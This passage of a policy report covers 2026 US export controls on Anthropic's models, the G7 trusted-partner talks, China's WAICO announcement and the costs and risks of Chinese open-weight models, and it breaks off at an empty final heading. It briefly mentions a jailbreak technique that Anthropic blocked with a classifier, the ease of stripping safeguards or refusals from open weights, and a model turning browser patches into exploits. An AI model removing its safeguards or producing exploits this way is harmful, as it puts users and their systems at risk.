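OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, then described the forum to reporters more narrowly, as a US-led forum for democratic countries whose standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)). His description comes closest to explaining how a trusted-partner scheme might work. A country would adopt the common standards and keep its access in return. Such a scheme would also suit the companies by giving them one set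 of rules and a safer export market. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, advised the G7 to accept the offer on condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the results be enforceable.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the leaders that democracies should make sure they produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, which would give the allies an alternative to American models.

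### Whether the guest countries took part

Macron said the leaders of the G7 and the five guest countries had all discussed AI with the executives on Wednesday. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for access at the session. Modi (2026) wrote afterwards that all democratic countries should have such models so that they can protect their critical information infrastructure. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, planned to argue that AI should not be a privilege for a limited group, according to New Kerala (2026).

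Guests were therefore present when leaders discussed access in general, but there is no sign that they joined Monday's talks with Lutnick. Lee arrived only on Tuesday, and Reuters' sources did not name the countries involved. Europeans did the visible lobbying. Modi's version of the idea was much wider than theirs because it would have made democracy the test, rather than American trust. It would still have excluded China and many of the governments that signed the WAICO agreement a month later.

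### What the leaders adopted

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Évian but did not agree on an access scheme. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that they had discussed access without agreeing on a joint declaration. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* found no binding commitments from the lunch. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the G7 statement on growth, which made cautious requests about frontier models, but Brazil and India do not appear among its supporters.

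Some later accounts made proposals sound like results. For example, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) lists a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme among the initiatives reported after the working session. It also quotes a unanimous commitment to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This commitment is close to what Altman asked for, but it does not give anyone access to a model.

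Macron told the closing press conference that the leaders had agreed to build a "platform" on which a number of democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about security. Ministers were to finalize the work at a September meeting. As Macron described it, the agreement was to cooperate on the risks of frontier models. He did not announce that France or anyone else would regain access to Mythos.

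### The lifting of the controls

The US government lifted the restriction in two steps after talks with Anthropic. Sacks had written in June that the administration hoped the company would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable remained (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Mayer Brown quotes Lutnick's letter as calling the approved organizations "trusted partners". Anthropic described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The first trusted partners to regain access to a model were therefore American. The allies had raised the idea of trusted partners over dinner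 eleven days earlier.

OpenAI used the phrase the same day. At the government's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

Lutnick withdrew the June controls entirely on 30 June. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned to the small group of approved organizations, which Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to expand.

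In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. It had offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It had also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of this required anything from the allies, and neither Lutnick's withdrawal nor Anthropic's announcement mentions the talks at Évian. Macron had been right that access would widen within weeks, but the available evidence suggests that the negotiations in Washington were the cause.

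### The powers Washington kept

Withdrawing the letter did not settle whether Lutnick had been entitled to send it. In the partial exemption of 26 June, he had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organizations at any time. After the licence requirements were lifted in full, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access when it saw fit. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its 2026 piece on the outcome *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

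Kessler confirmed in July that the department could easily act again. The bureau had sent the June letter without a review by other departments, which Kessler said it did not need. State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order.

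The order is officially voluntary, but that remark makes it look less so. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the framework a de facto licensing system. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but OpenAI's experience supports the description, because the company held back a product at the government's request and launched it widely after the government agreed.

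During the shutdown Anthropic also amended its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, which presumes that the company did so to comply with the order. If Anthropic can identify its customers' nationalities, it could carry out another such order as written. Americans would keep their access, so there would be less pressure at home to lift the restriction on foreigners.

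### Access since July

Foreign customers regained access to Fable without becoming trusted partners. By September its successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic now sells *Claude Fable 5.2* to individuals and companies on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

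Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a trusted-partner scheme for Mythos. Before the order, Anthropic had planned to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and it resumed that work with the administration in July. The European Union was then still in talks to join and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. It had also sent a delegation to the United States to discuss the terms of a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models. A Commission spokesman said European legislation was not up for negotiation.

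Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to have a say in how Washington controls such technologies, so that they could apply similar standards instead of having a system imposed on them. Neither the Glasswing expansion nor the withdrawal of the controls gave them a say. Anthropic admits organizations to Glasswing in coordination with the US government, and hospitals and banks in countries allied with the United States are not automatically entitled to a place.

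## What was said in Beijing on 17 June

Wang Yi launched a white paper while America's allies were negotiating for access to two American AI models. The paper covered subjects ranging from peacekeeping to biodiversity, and AI was a small part of it. According to Xinhua's live page, Wang appeared with four other officials: Zhou Haibing of the National Development and Reform Commission, the vice foreign minister Miao Deyu, Jin Xin of the Communist Party's international department, and Zhao Fengtao of the government's aid agency. The host, Mo Gaoyi, runs the State Council Information Office, which handles the government's publicity and issued the paper.

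The white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions* (2026), mainly defends the Global Governance Initiative that Xi proposed in September 2025. China says nearly 160 countries and international organizations support the initiative. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) condenses the 45-page paper into three propositions: power should be spread among more countries, the UN should stay at the centre, and the Global South should have more influence over the rules.

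### AI in the white paper

AI comes up in four of the white paper's five parts, usually in a list. China mentions the misuse of AI as a new security risk, along with climate change, food shortages and terrorism, and counts AI among the fields that still lack rules. In one sentence, it sets out the principle that governments should guard "the red line of security and ethics" and share AI's benefits openly and on equal terms. Near the end, China lists AI as one of six areas, including trade and outer space, where it urgently wants better cooperation.

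The main passage is two paragraphs long and comes between climate change and public health, in a chapter on the public goods that China provides. Most of it lists past work, including the 2023 initiative, the UN resolution and the capacity-building plan. China claims to have built a "Digital South" project but doesn't explain what it does. China also calls for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times, a subject that the 2024 UN resolution left out.

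The white paper gives WAICO half a sentence, which says that China "has proposed" the organization. It gives a separate panel to the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong body that China initiated in 2022. Thirty-three countries signed that body's convention in May 2025, the convention entered into force that August, and the organization began work in October. The difference in space may mean little, since a body that already exists is easier to promote. Still, the white paper gives no indication that WAICO was a month away from signature.

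In the paper, China promises no money for AI, although it lists sums for other causes, such as 1.5 billion yuan for a biodiversity fund. Chatham House found no major new financial commitments in the paper and asked whether China would pay for the leading role it wants.

WAICO also fits a little awkwardly with the paper's general argument. In the preface, China urges countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel", and later warns against fragmented governance. As in 2025, China did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work.

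China harshly criticizes the United States without naming it. It says "a certain major power" has left international organizations, cut off their funding and blocked Security Council resolutions. It also says "some countries" have started trade wars and tech wars and stretched the idea of national security to hold back other countries' technology. Its complaint about "small yards with high walls" refers to the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" slogan for its technology controls. None of these criticisms mentions access to AI models.

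### Wang on the organization

Wang's announcement about WAICO was one sentence long. He said China was stepping up preparations to set up the organization and welcomed all parties to join and promote AI for good together, according to the Chinese text in Science and Technology Daily's *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理* (2026).

English versions vary slightly. Wang's verb, *choujian*, means to prepare to set something up, but Xinhua's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) translated this as "accelerating the establishment", which sounds closer to completion. "All parties" is vague in both Chinese and English. Quartz took it to mean any nation. The government's English summary, the State Council Information Office's *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026), uses "a broad range of stakeholders", which normally includes companies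 and universities, but the parties that signed the agreement in July were states.

In these accounts Wang gave no date, budget or list of interested governments, though the signing was only 29 days away.

He returned to AI when a journalist asked how China would turn the Global Governance Initiative into practical results. Xinhua's Chinese report lists four areas of work for 2026. AI falls under new fields of governance, together with the green transition and the stability of supply chains, and Wang asked how governments can make sure that technology serves people. The third area was new platforms. In Xinhua's account, Wang mentioned the mediation organization and China's bid for Xiamen to host the secretariat of a marine biodiversity treaty under this heading, but not WAICO, which might be expected there.

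### Zhou on open technology

Zhou answered the question about China's efforts on AI governance, and most of what journalists quoted on technology came from him. He reviewed China's record, said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and described the training China gives developing countries. He also mentioned AI cooperation through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. The Next Web credits Wang with that remark, but Science and Technology Daily and Zhao Jia of China Daily attribute it to Zhou.

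In his most quoted sentence, Zhou said that China had vigorously developed an open-source ecosystem, promoted the worldwide sharing of technical results and of experience in using them, and firmly rejected closed, exclusive development and technological monopoly. The Next Web thought the language was "aimed directly at Washington". Many listeners probably heard it that way, since he spoke five days after the order against Anthropic, and Zhou must have known they would. But his literal words described China's own approach to AI and named no other country, and China had been objecting to "exclusive groups" in AI since 2023.

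Zhou ended with safety, which the English-language reports mostly left out. According to Science and Technology Daily, he said that China would control risks, put more effort into prevention and explore cooperation with other countries on supervising AI. Joint supervision is hard to combine with the open source he also promised, because anyone can download and modify open models. He did not explain how governments would supervise them, and unfortunately nobody seems to have asked him.

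Quartz and The Next Web both misname Zhou Haibing (周海兵) as "Zhao Haibing", perhaps because Zhao Fengtao, the aid official, was on the same platform.

### The origin of "free AI"

Neither man offered free AI models in any of these accounts. The white paper advertises free treatment for cataracts, heart disease and dental defects, but it contains no similar offer of AI and does not mention open-source models.

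The phrase "free AI" came from The Next Web, which reported in its headline that China was pitching free AI to the developing world and in its summary that China was offering "cheap/free models". The article quotes no official saying this. The reporter combined the announcement about WAICO and the training programmes with the availability of downloadable models from companies such as DeepSeek. Quartz also mentioned the low price of Chinese models without attributing the point to an official.

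Both articles are probably based on the same CNBC story. Quartz credits CNBC with the translation of Wang's remarks. The Next Web doesn't, but it misspells Zhou's name the same way Quartz does, and its quotation from Wang matches word for word the one in a published summary of Evelyn Cheng's *China pushes for global AI cooperation organization, criticizes trade wars*. In that summary, Cheng contrasts the American and Chinese approaches to AI but does not use the phrase "free AI".

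Chinese open-weight models were free to download, and Zhou presented open source as part of the Chinese way of doing things, so the headline has some basis. But "pitches" suggests an offer that a government could accept, and there was none. A ministry in Nairobi could download DeepSeek's weights both before and after 17 June, whether or not Kenya joined WAICO. The companies decide what to release, and neither Wang nor Zhou promised that the companies would keep releasing their best models.

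The Next Web calls China's capacity-building plan "AI Capacity Building for All", a name that may add to the confusion. The Chinese word translated as "for all" is *puhui*, which means inclusive or of benefit to everyone, not free of charge.

### Whether China timed the event for the G7

The Next Web called the timing "deliberate", citing the order against Anthropic and the call by Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an American-led coalition. The call can't have influenced Wang, who spoke hours before the companies' executives proposed the coalition to the leaders over lunch.

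The reports about trusted partners came earlier, but probably too late to have prompted the white paper. Xinhua (2026) announced the paper and the news conference at 10:46 a.m. on 16 June, which was 4:46 a.m. in Évian, only hours after the dinner where diplomats raised access with Lutnick. China published the 45-page paper in eight languages, according to Xinhua's main English story, and could not have written, cleared and translated it overnight. The most recent dated figure in the paper is from March 2026, so much of the drafting may well have come before the American order too.

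It is harder to rule out that China chose the week of the summit in advance. France had set the dates months earlier, and a G7 meeting would be a natural time to publish a complaint that a few rich countries dominate the world. In the white paper, China writes that "exclusive governing clubs" are losing their foundation. It does not name the G7, but the G7 seems to fit that description as well as any group does.

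China also had its own reasons for choosing June. The WAICO agreement was to be signed at the Shanghai conference a month later, and an open invitation in mid-June gave undecided governments a last public reminder. Chatham House called the timing "no coincidence" and noted that the paper appeared just as the G7 published its own prescriptions. But it attributed the timing to the declining American willingness to lead, a much slower change that would explain a paper published in May or September equally well.

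China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not connect the two events at its press conference that afternoon. Its transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026* (2026), contains nothing about the G7. Lin mentioned WAICO in one clause, together with the mediation body and a World Data Organization. An AFP reporter asked about reports that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies. Lin replied that the United States should stop "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing" trade and technology. The white paper uses the same three verbs, so this was a stock line. Lin did not cite the order against Anthropic as an example, though he easily could have.

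China had reason to show restraint, since it had joined the G7's videoconference on economic imbalances six days earlier, and The Next Web reported that Beijing and Washington had agreed in May to work together on AI guardrails. On this evidence, the event most likely followed China's own diplomatic calendar. Officials may have welcomed the overlap with the summit, and one of them may have picked the week for it, but there is very little evidence that Wang was responding to the trusted-partners idea.

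### The coverage

Chinese state media covered WAICO in its own right, but as a minor item. Xinhua's one-sentence English report is timestamped 10:47 a.m., 47 minutes after the start. China Daily published a longer article shortly after noon, then covered another announcement. In *China to host first Xiong'an Global Governance Forum this autumn* (2026), Zhao Jia reported that Wang would bring foreign guests to discuss global governance in Xiong'an, the new city China is building south of Beijing.

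Chinese editors mostly gave the white paper's larger theme more prominence than AI. China Daily's *Nation outlines pathway to a more just, equitable world* (2026) opens with the white paper's aim of building international agreement on reform. Xinhua's long Chinese overview of 18 June gives AI one paragraph, after sections on the initiative's popularity and on poverty reduction. Science and Technology Daily did put AI in its headline, as one would expect given its readership. None of these reports contrasts Wang's invitation with the talks in Évian. They present China as supplying the world with ideas, whereas The Next Web described it as competing with the United States for customers.

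American and European coverage also varied. Business and technology outlets drew the contrast with the G7. Chatham House wrote mainly about money and the UN and barely mentioned AI. MLex's *China white paper stresses AI cooperation, trade in global governance* (2026), written for people who follow regulation, connected AI with supply chains and with developing countries' access to technology.

The rivalry was explicit in Évian. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) quotes Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia and attended the lunch. He wanted the G7 and its allies to win the AI race and keep "autocratic countries" from taking the lead. No official in Beijing spoke as bluntly about the G7 that day.

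Asian media outside mainland China paid more attention to rules and representation. In Hong Kong, Orange Wang's *The white paper making China's case for new rules* (2026) presented China as a would-be champion of rules for AI and outer space, and RTHK (2026) quoted the foreign minister on outer space, the polar regions and cyberspace. In Pakistan, Dawn's *China calls for more Global South voices to be heard* (2026) led with developing countries' weak position at the UN and noted that such briefings were rare.

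## What free AI gives a developing country

The phrase "free AI" refers to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, which cost almost nothing to download. But few public bodies in poor countries own the hardware needed to run the largest ones.

### What a user gets

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. At first people could use the model only through Moonshot's own service. Eleven days later the company published the weights, which total 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Downloading them at 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours.

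The user then loads the weights onto their own machines with free software, and questions and answers can stay on those machines. A tax office could so use the model to process confidential returns. The model would also keep working through a ban like the one in June. The South African Mail & Guardian argues that a service cannot support national infrastructure if a change in another country's export laws can disable it.

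Free models come with different licence conditions. Zhipu, another Chinese company, released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 under Apache 2.0, according to Xiong's *The AI Spring Festival and the Watchtower*. Both licences let anyone use, change and resell the model without payment, provided they keep the legal notices. Moonshot is stricter. In July 2025, it asked only very large commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name, according to Willison (2026). A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3, though internal use is still free. A hospital group could run K3 for its own doctors, but a national telecoms company would almost certainly have to negotiate before offering it to local businesses.

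Users can also change the model, which matters a great deal for languages that the big companies neglect. To fine-tune a model, developers collect examples of good answers in, say, Hausa, and adjust the weights until the model's answers come closer to the examples. They often train only a small set of extra weights, which takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages, according to Xiong, which gives developers a head start. But a list of supported languages does not show how well the model writes each one, and somebody still has to gather text for languages that are mostly spoken rather than written. Customers who adapt a closed model lose their adapted version if they lose access to the model.

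### What the hardware costs

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's public description of its model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. Moonshot stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator (the specialized chip that runs such a model), has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights requires ten H200s.

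Ten H200s would not quite be enough in practice, because the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which fills just over eleven. The format also stores scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers, and some parts of a model usually keep higher precision, which would explain the extra size. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, the buyer needs two servers, or sixteen chips.

The model also needs working memory for each conversation it is handling, because it stores intermediate results for all the text it has read. K3 can take in a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at a time, and a ministry would have many people using it at once. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out accelerators, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 of them for a working service. Thunder Compute also says that K3 can't run on any single server. That seems too strong, since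 Moonshot's page on Dell's model hub lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible, and eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Such a server could hold the weights and serve a modest number of people.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, less than 4% of the total. It has 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them per token. This saves a lot of computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

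Rental prices vary by provider, contract and month, so these figures are only illustrative. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, sixteen would cost about $420,000 a year and 64 about $1.7 million, whether or not they were in use. If another company ran the same model for $2 per million tokens, the $1.7 million would buy about 840 billion tokens, or 420 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. A civil service of 10,000 people would have to ask around 170 questions per person every working day to use them up, or more than 40 if the price per token were four times as high. Most ministries would not use enough tokens to make running their own machines cheaper, but a country that relied heavily on agents might, because agents work through long tasks by themselves and use far more tokens than a person asking questions.

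The cheapest way to use a large free model is usually to pay someone else to run it, and that provider can cut off access. But companies in many countries can run Kimi or DeepSeek, so a customer who loses one host can move to another. Anthropic's customers have less protection, because Anthropic alone decides who may run Fable.

Moonshot's new licence weakens this advantage a little, because Washington can more easily stop a host that needs a contract with Moonshot than one that only downloads a file. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and that a signed agreement would make it harder for a court to deny that a transaction exists. Sanctions on Moonshot would also block American hosts from dealing with it.

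Smaller models need much less hardware. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each would take 372 gigabytes, or three H200s. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 15 gigabytes and would fit on a good desktop graphics card. It would be worse at difficult reasoning and long programming jobs, but much office work involves neither. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. For a government that wants to translate forms or sort complaints, a small model on its own computer is probably the most useful part of "free AI".

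The country also needs engineers to keep the machines running, but they are scarce and can earn more abroad. Training places such as the 5,000 described in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) could help if trainees learned to run and adapt models rather than to use a particular company's app.

Electricity is a problem in many of the same countries. Sixty-four H200s can draw about 45 kilowatts before cooling. The Mail & Guardian and the Associated Press of Pakistan present Chinese models as suited to weak grids, and both repeat a finding that DeepSeek drains a phone battery 67% more slowly than comparable proprietary models. But DeepSeek's large models run on servers, so the drain on a phone depends mainly on how the company wrote its app. The figure does not indicate how much power a data centre in Lusaka would need to run the models.

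### Who uses Chinese open models

Most of the adoption figures come from two American platforms, which count different things. One is OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. A study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through it found that the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, calls this their share of global usage, which is an overstatement because OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices and switch easily. The figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT through its app and everyone who runs a Chinese model on their own machines.

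Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American models for 15.8%, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan. The Chinese lead has since grown much larger, at least for one company, Alibaba. In the six months to mid-August 2026, its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Zhang (2026), *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

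Qwen's 3 billion downloads overstate its number of users, because Alibaba has published more than 460 versions, a developer may try several of them, and automated systems often download the same files again every time they start. The number of models that other people have built from Qwen is a better sign of real use. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, puts these derivatives at over 100,000 by March. Zhang reports that the Qwen team counted more than 300,000 in August. The number is unlikely to have tripled in five months, so the two sources probably counted different things. Either figure makes Qwen a very common starting point for developers.

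On a visit to Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that a growing share of Chinese labs' income came from abroad (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Some of it came from rich countries. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) describes Chinese models making inroads in the United States because they are affordable and efficient.

These numbers don't measure how much developing countries use the models, because a download in Singapore may end up on a server in Jakarta or Frankfurt. Named cases are more informative, but there are few of them. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Chinese officials and executives at a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July, where they told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere that open-source AI could help their economies. The African officials it quotes had not committed themselves. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs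 Tanzania's ICT Commission, was developing a national model that local start-ups could build with either Chinese or American models, and thought America was still ahead. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, so his caution is not a sign of hostility to China.

Cameroon was testing a small model for civil servants, trained on the government's own data and run on an IBM mainframe. Capelouto's two examples of institutions more comfortable with Chinese AI for their localized models, Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco, are both wealthy. There may be many unreported deployments, since nobody has to register a download. But there is much less public evidence that poor countries' governments have come to depend on Chinese open models than the download figures would suggest.

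### How far the open models are behind

The best open models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Kimi K3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, estimated in July that K3 had narrowed the gap to three to five months, from six to nine. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

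In Moonshot's own results, K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 92.6. Fable led by 53.3 to 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test of expert knowledge, when neither model could use tools, and by 66.1 to 58.3 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming jobs, but Fable switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable's score.

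Public tests may also overstate the performance of open models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private tests. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The analysis covers too few tests to be conclusive, but a government should try a model on its own documents before relying on a published score.

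The allies at Évian most wanted access in cybersecurity, where the gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October. In May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios.

A three-month lag matters little to a school or a clinic. Two years ago, getting for free what the richest companies had been selling a few months earlier would have seemed remarkable. But these comparisons all use the largest open models. A country that can only afford to run a model with 30 billion parameters lags by more than any of these figures, and paying a host to run a larger one means giving up some independence.

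### Censorship and safeguards

Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political content, and these rules still influence the models' output when they are used abroad. Capelouto found many officials in Geneva wary of models that have undisclosed training data and that studies have shown to frame sensitive topics as Beijing does. An economic agency that used DeepSeek to study semiconductor policy might get answers influenced by China's position on Taiwan, and one team that tested the model for such problems found this influence in its answers.

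Capelouto reports two replies from defenders of the models. Noema, an American magazine, argued that Western models also have built-in attitudes, and that open weights at least let people alter them. The China analyst Samm Sacks said that Chinese open models do not censor uniformly, that some answer questions abroad that they might refuse in China, and that users can change the restrictions.

The second reply holds for refusals, which are easy to see and which a competent developer can usually train away. Slanted answers are harder to fix because the user has to notice them first, and a small agency with one engineer is unlikely to test for slant on subjects it never thought about. The slant hardly matters for translating crop advice, but a foreign ministry that uses the model to summarize the news should worry about it, and about American models for similar reasons.

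Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards against misuse, so the developer's main chance to reduce the danger comes before release. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that regulators were mostly concerned with information security and political content. Several people they met argued that American limits on chips made this worse, because labs short of computing power do less testing. That may well be true, but companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument.

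Developing countries may be more exposed than rich ones to cyberattacks that use free AI models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Offices with old computers and no technical staff tend to receive updates last. But defenders in developing countries can use the same models to look for weaknesses, without an American official's approval. Which side gains more depends largely on who has the staff to use the models, which puts poor countries at a disadvantage.

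### Dependence on Chinese clouds and American chips

A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers begin with promises of partnership and end in "dependency on Chinese infrastructure". There is certainly a commercial interest, and the Takshashila Institution lists the spread of Chinese cloud services among the reasons for giving models away. A government that starts with free Qwen weights and then finds the hardware too expensive may well turn to Alibaba, which knows the model best and can offer a complete service. According to Interconnected, Alibaba has also tried offering its most advanced version of Qwen only on its own cloud.

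But the weights do not force anyone onto a Chinese cloud, as Cameroon's IBM mainframe and Moonshot's Dell-compatible release suggest. A country that runs its own models depends more on American chips. All the arithmetic above used Nvidia hardware, which Washington can stop a country from buying. *La IA de código abierto es una cobertura imperfecta* (Kwok, 2026) calls open-source AI an imperfect hedge against American power for companies and governments trying to get around Washington's restrictions. Open weights protect a country against a letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic, but they don't help it replace a broken accelerator.

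Huawei offers an alternative, but people in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that its accelerators were roughly two generations behind the leading international chips. Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system. This works fairly well for training but does much less to lower the cost of each answer, which a country running an already trained model has to pay.

### Whether Chinese companies can afford it

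The economist Alicia García Herrero doubts that giving models away is a sound business, because Chinese AI companies make so little profit. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company can give it away and earn money from a small number of paying users. Every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, and if the model's weights are open, another company can run it and collect the fee.

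Moonshot has had both problems. Demand for K3 was so high that the company had to pause new sign-ups for lack of computing power, and until the new licence, hosts could sell its earlier models without sharing the revenue. Graylin and colleagues report that text-based AI services bring in little money in China. Fortune (2026) also reported in June that a smaller pool of domestic profit pushes Chinese companies towards open models and foreign customers. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes the industry's profitability as weak and its open models as a bet on future revenue. In December 2025, Stanford University's HAI institute had concluded that it was uncertain whether the companies' ways of earning money from open models would last.

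Investors seem less worried. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with the backing of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. That would pay for several more generations of models, but it does not answer García Herrero's objection, since investors can fund an unprofitable company for years. Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and owes its valuation partly to the expectation that the state will support it. If they are right, the supply of free DeepSeek models depends less on the market than on what the Chinese government wants.

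Companies open their models partly to attract attention. According to Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and opened later ones because hardly anyone had noticed the first. A company has less reason to open its models for attention once it is famous, and the K3 licence may be a first step away from openness. If Moonshot closed its next model or went bankrupt, its users would get no more improvements, and because the leading models change every few months, the model they had would soon be outdated.

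### The November rule on remote access to chips

American limits on chips have made the free models harder to produce, but they also helped to create them. Fortune (2026) argued in August that China turned to open source because of these limits, not as part of a grand strategy. Companies that could not buy the best chips had to design cheaper models, and by publishing the weights they got researchers around the world to help improve them. Moonshot, for instance, estimates that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much from the same amount of training as K2's.

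Besides improving efficiency, Chinese labs rented the chips they could not import. Graylin and colleagues found that the labs still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation or similar hardware, in data centres outside China. Earlier controls had focused on shipments of chips to China, which renting chips abroad did not require.

The US government has restricted this arrangement since 19 November by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI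 model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

Those are forecasts about a rule that was a few weeks old at the start of December, and Moonshot has an interest in making the damage sound serious. Chinese labs have adapted to each earlier restriction, so Graylin thinks further tightening brings smaller returns. Even so, American chip policy now indirectly affects developing countries that rely on Chinese open models, because if Moonshot releases half as many major models, its users in Nairobi get half as many major improvements.

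### Signs that China may hold models back

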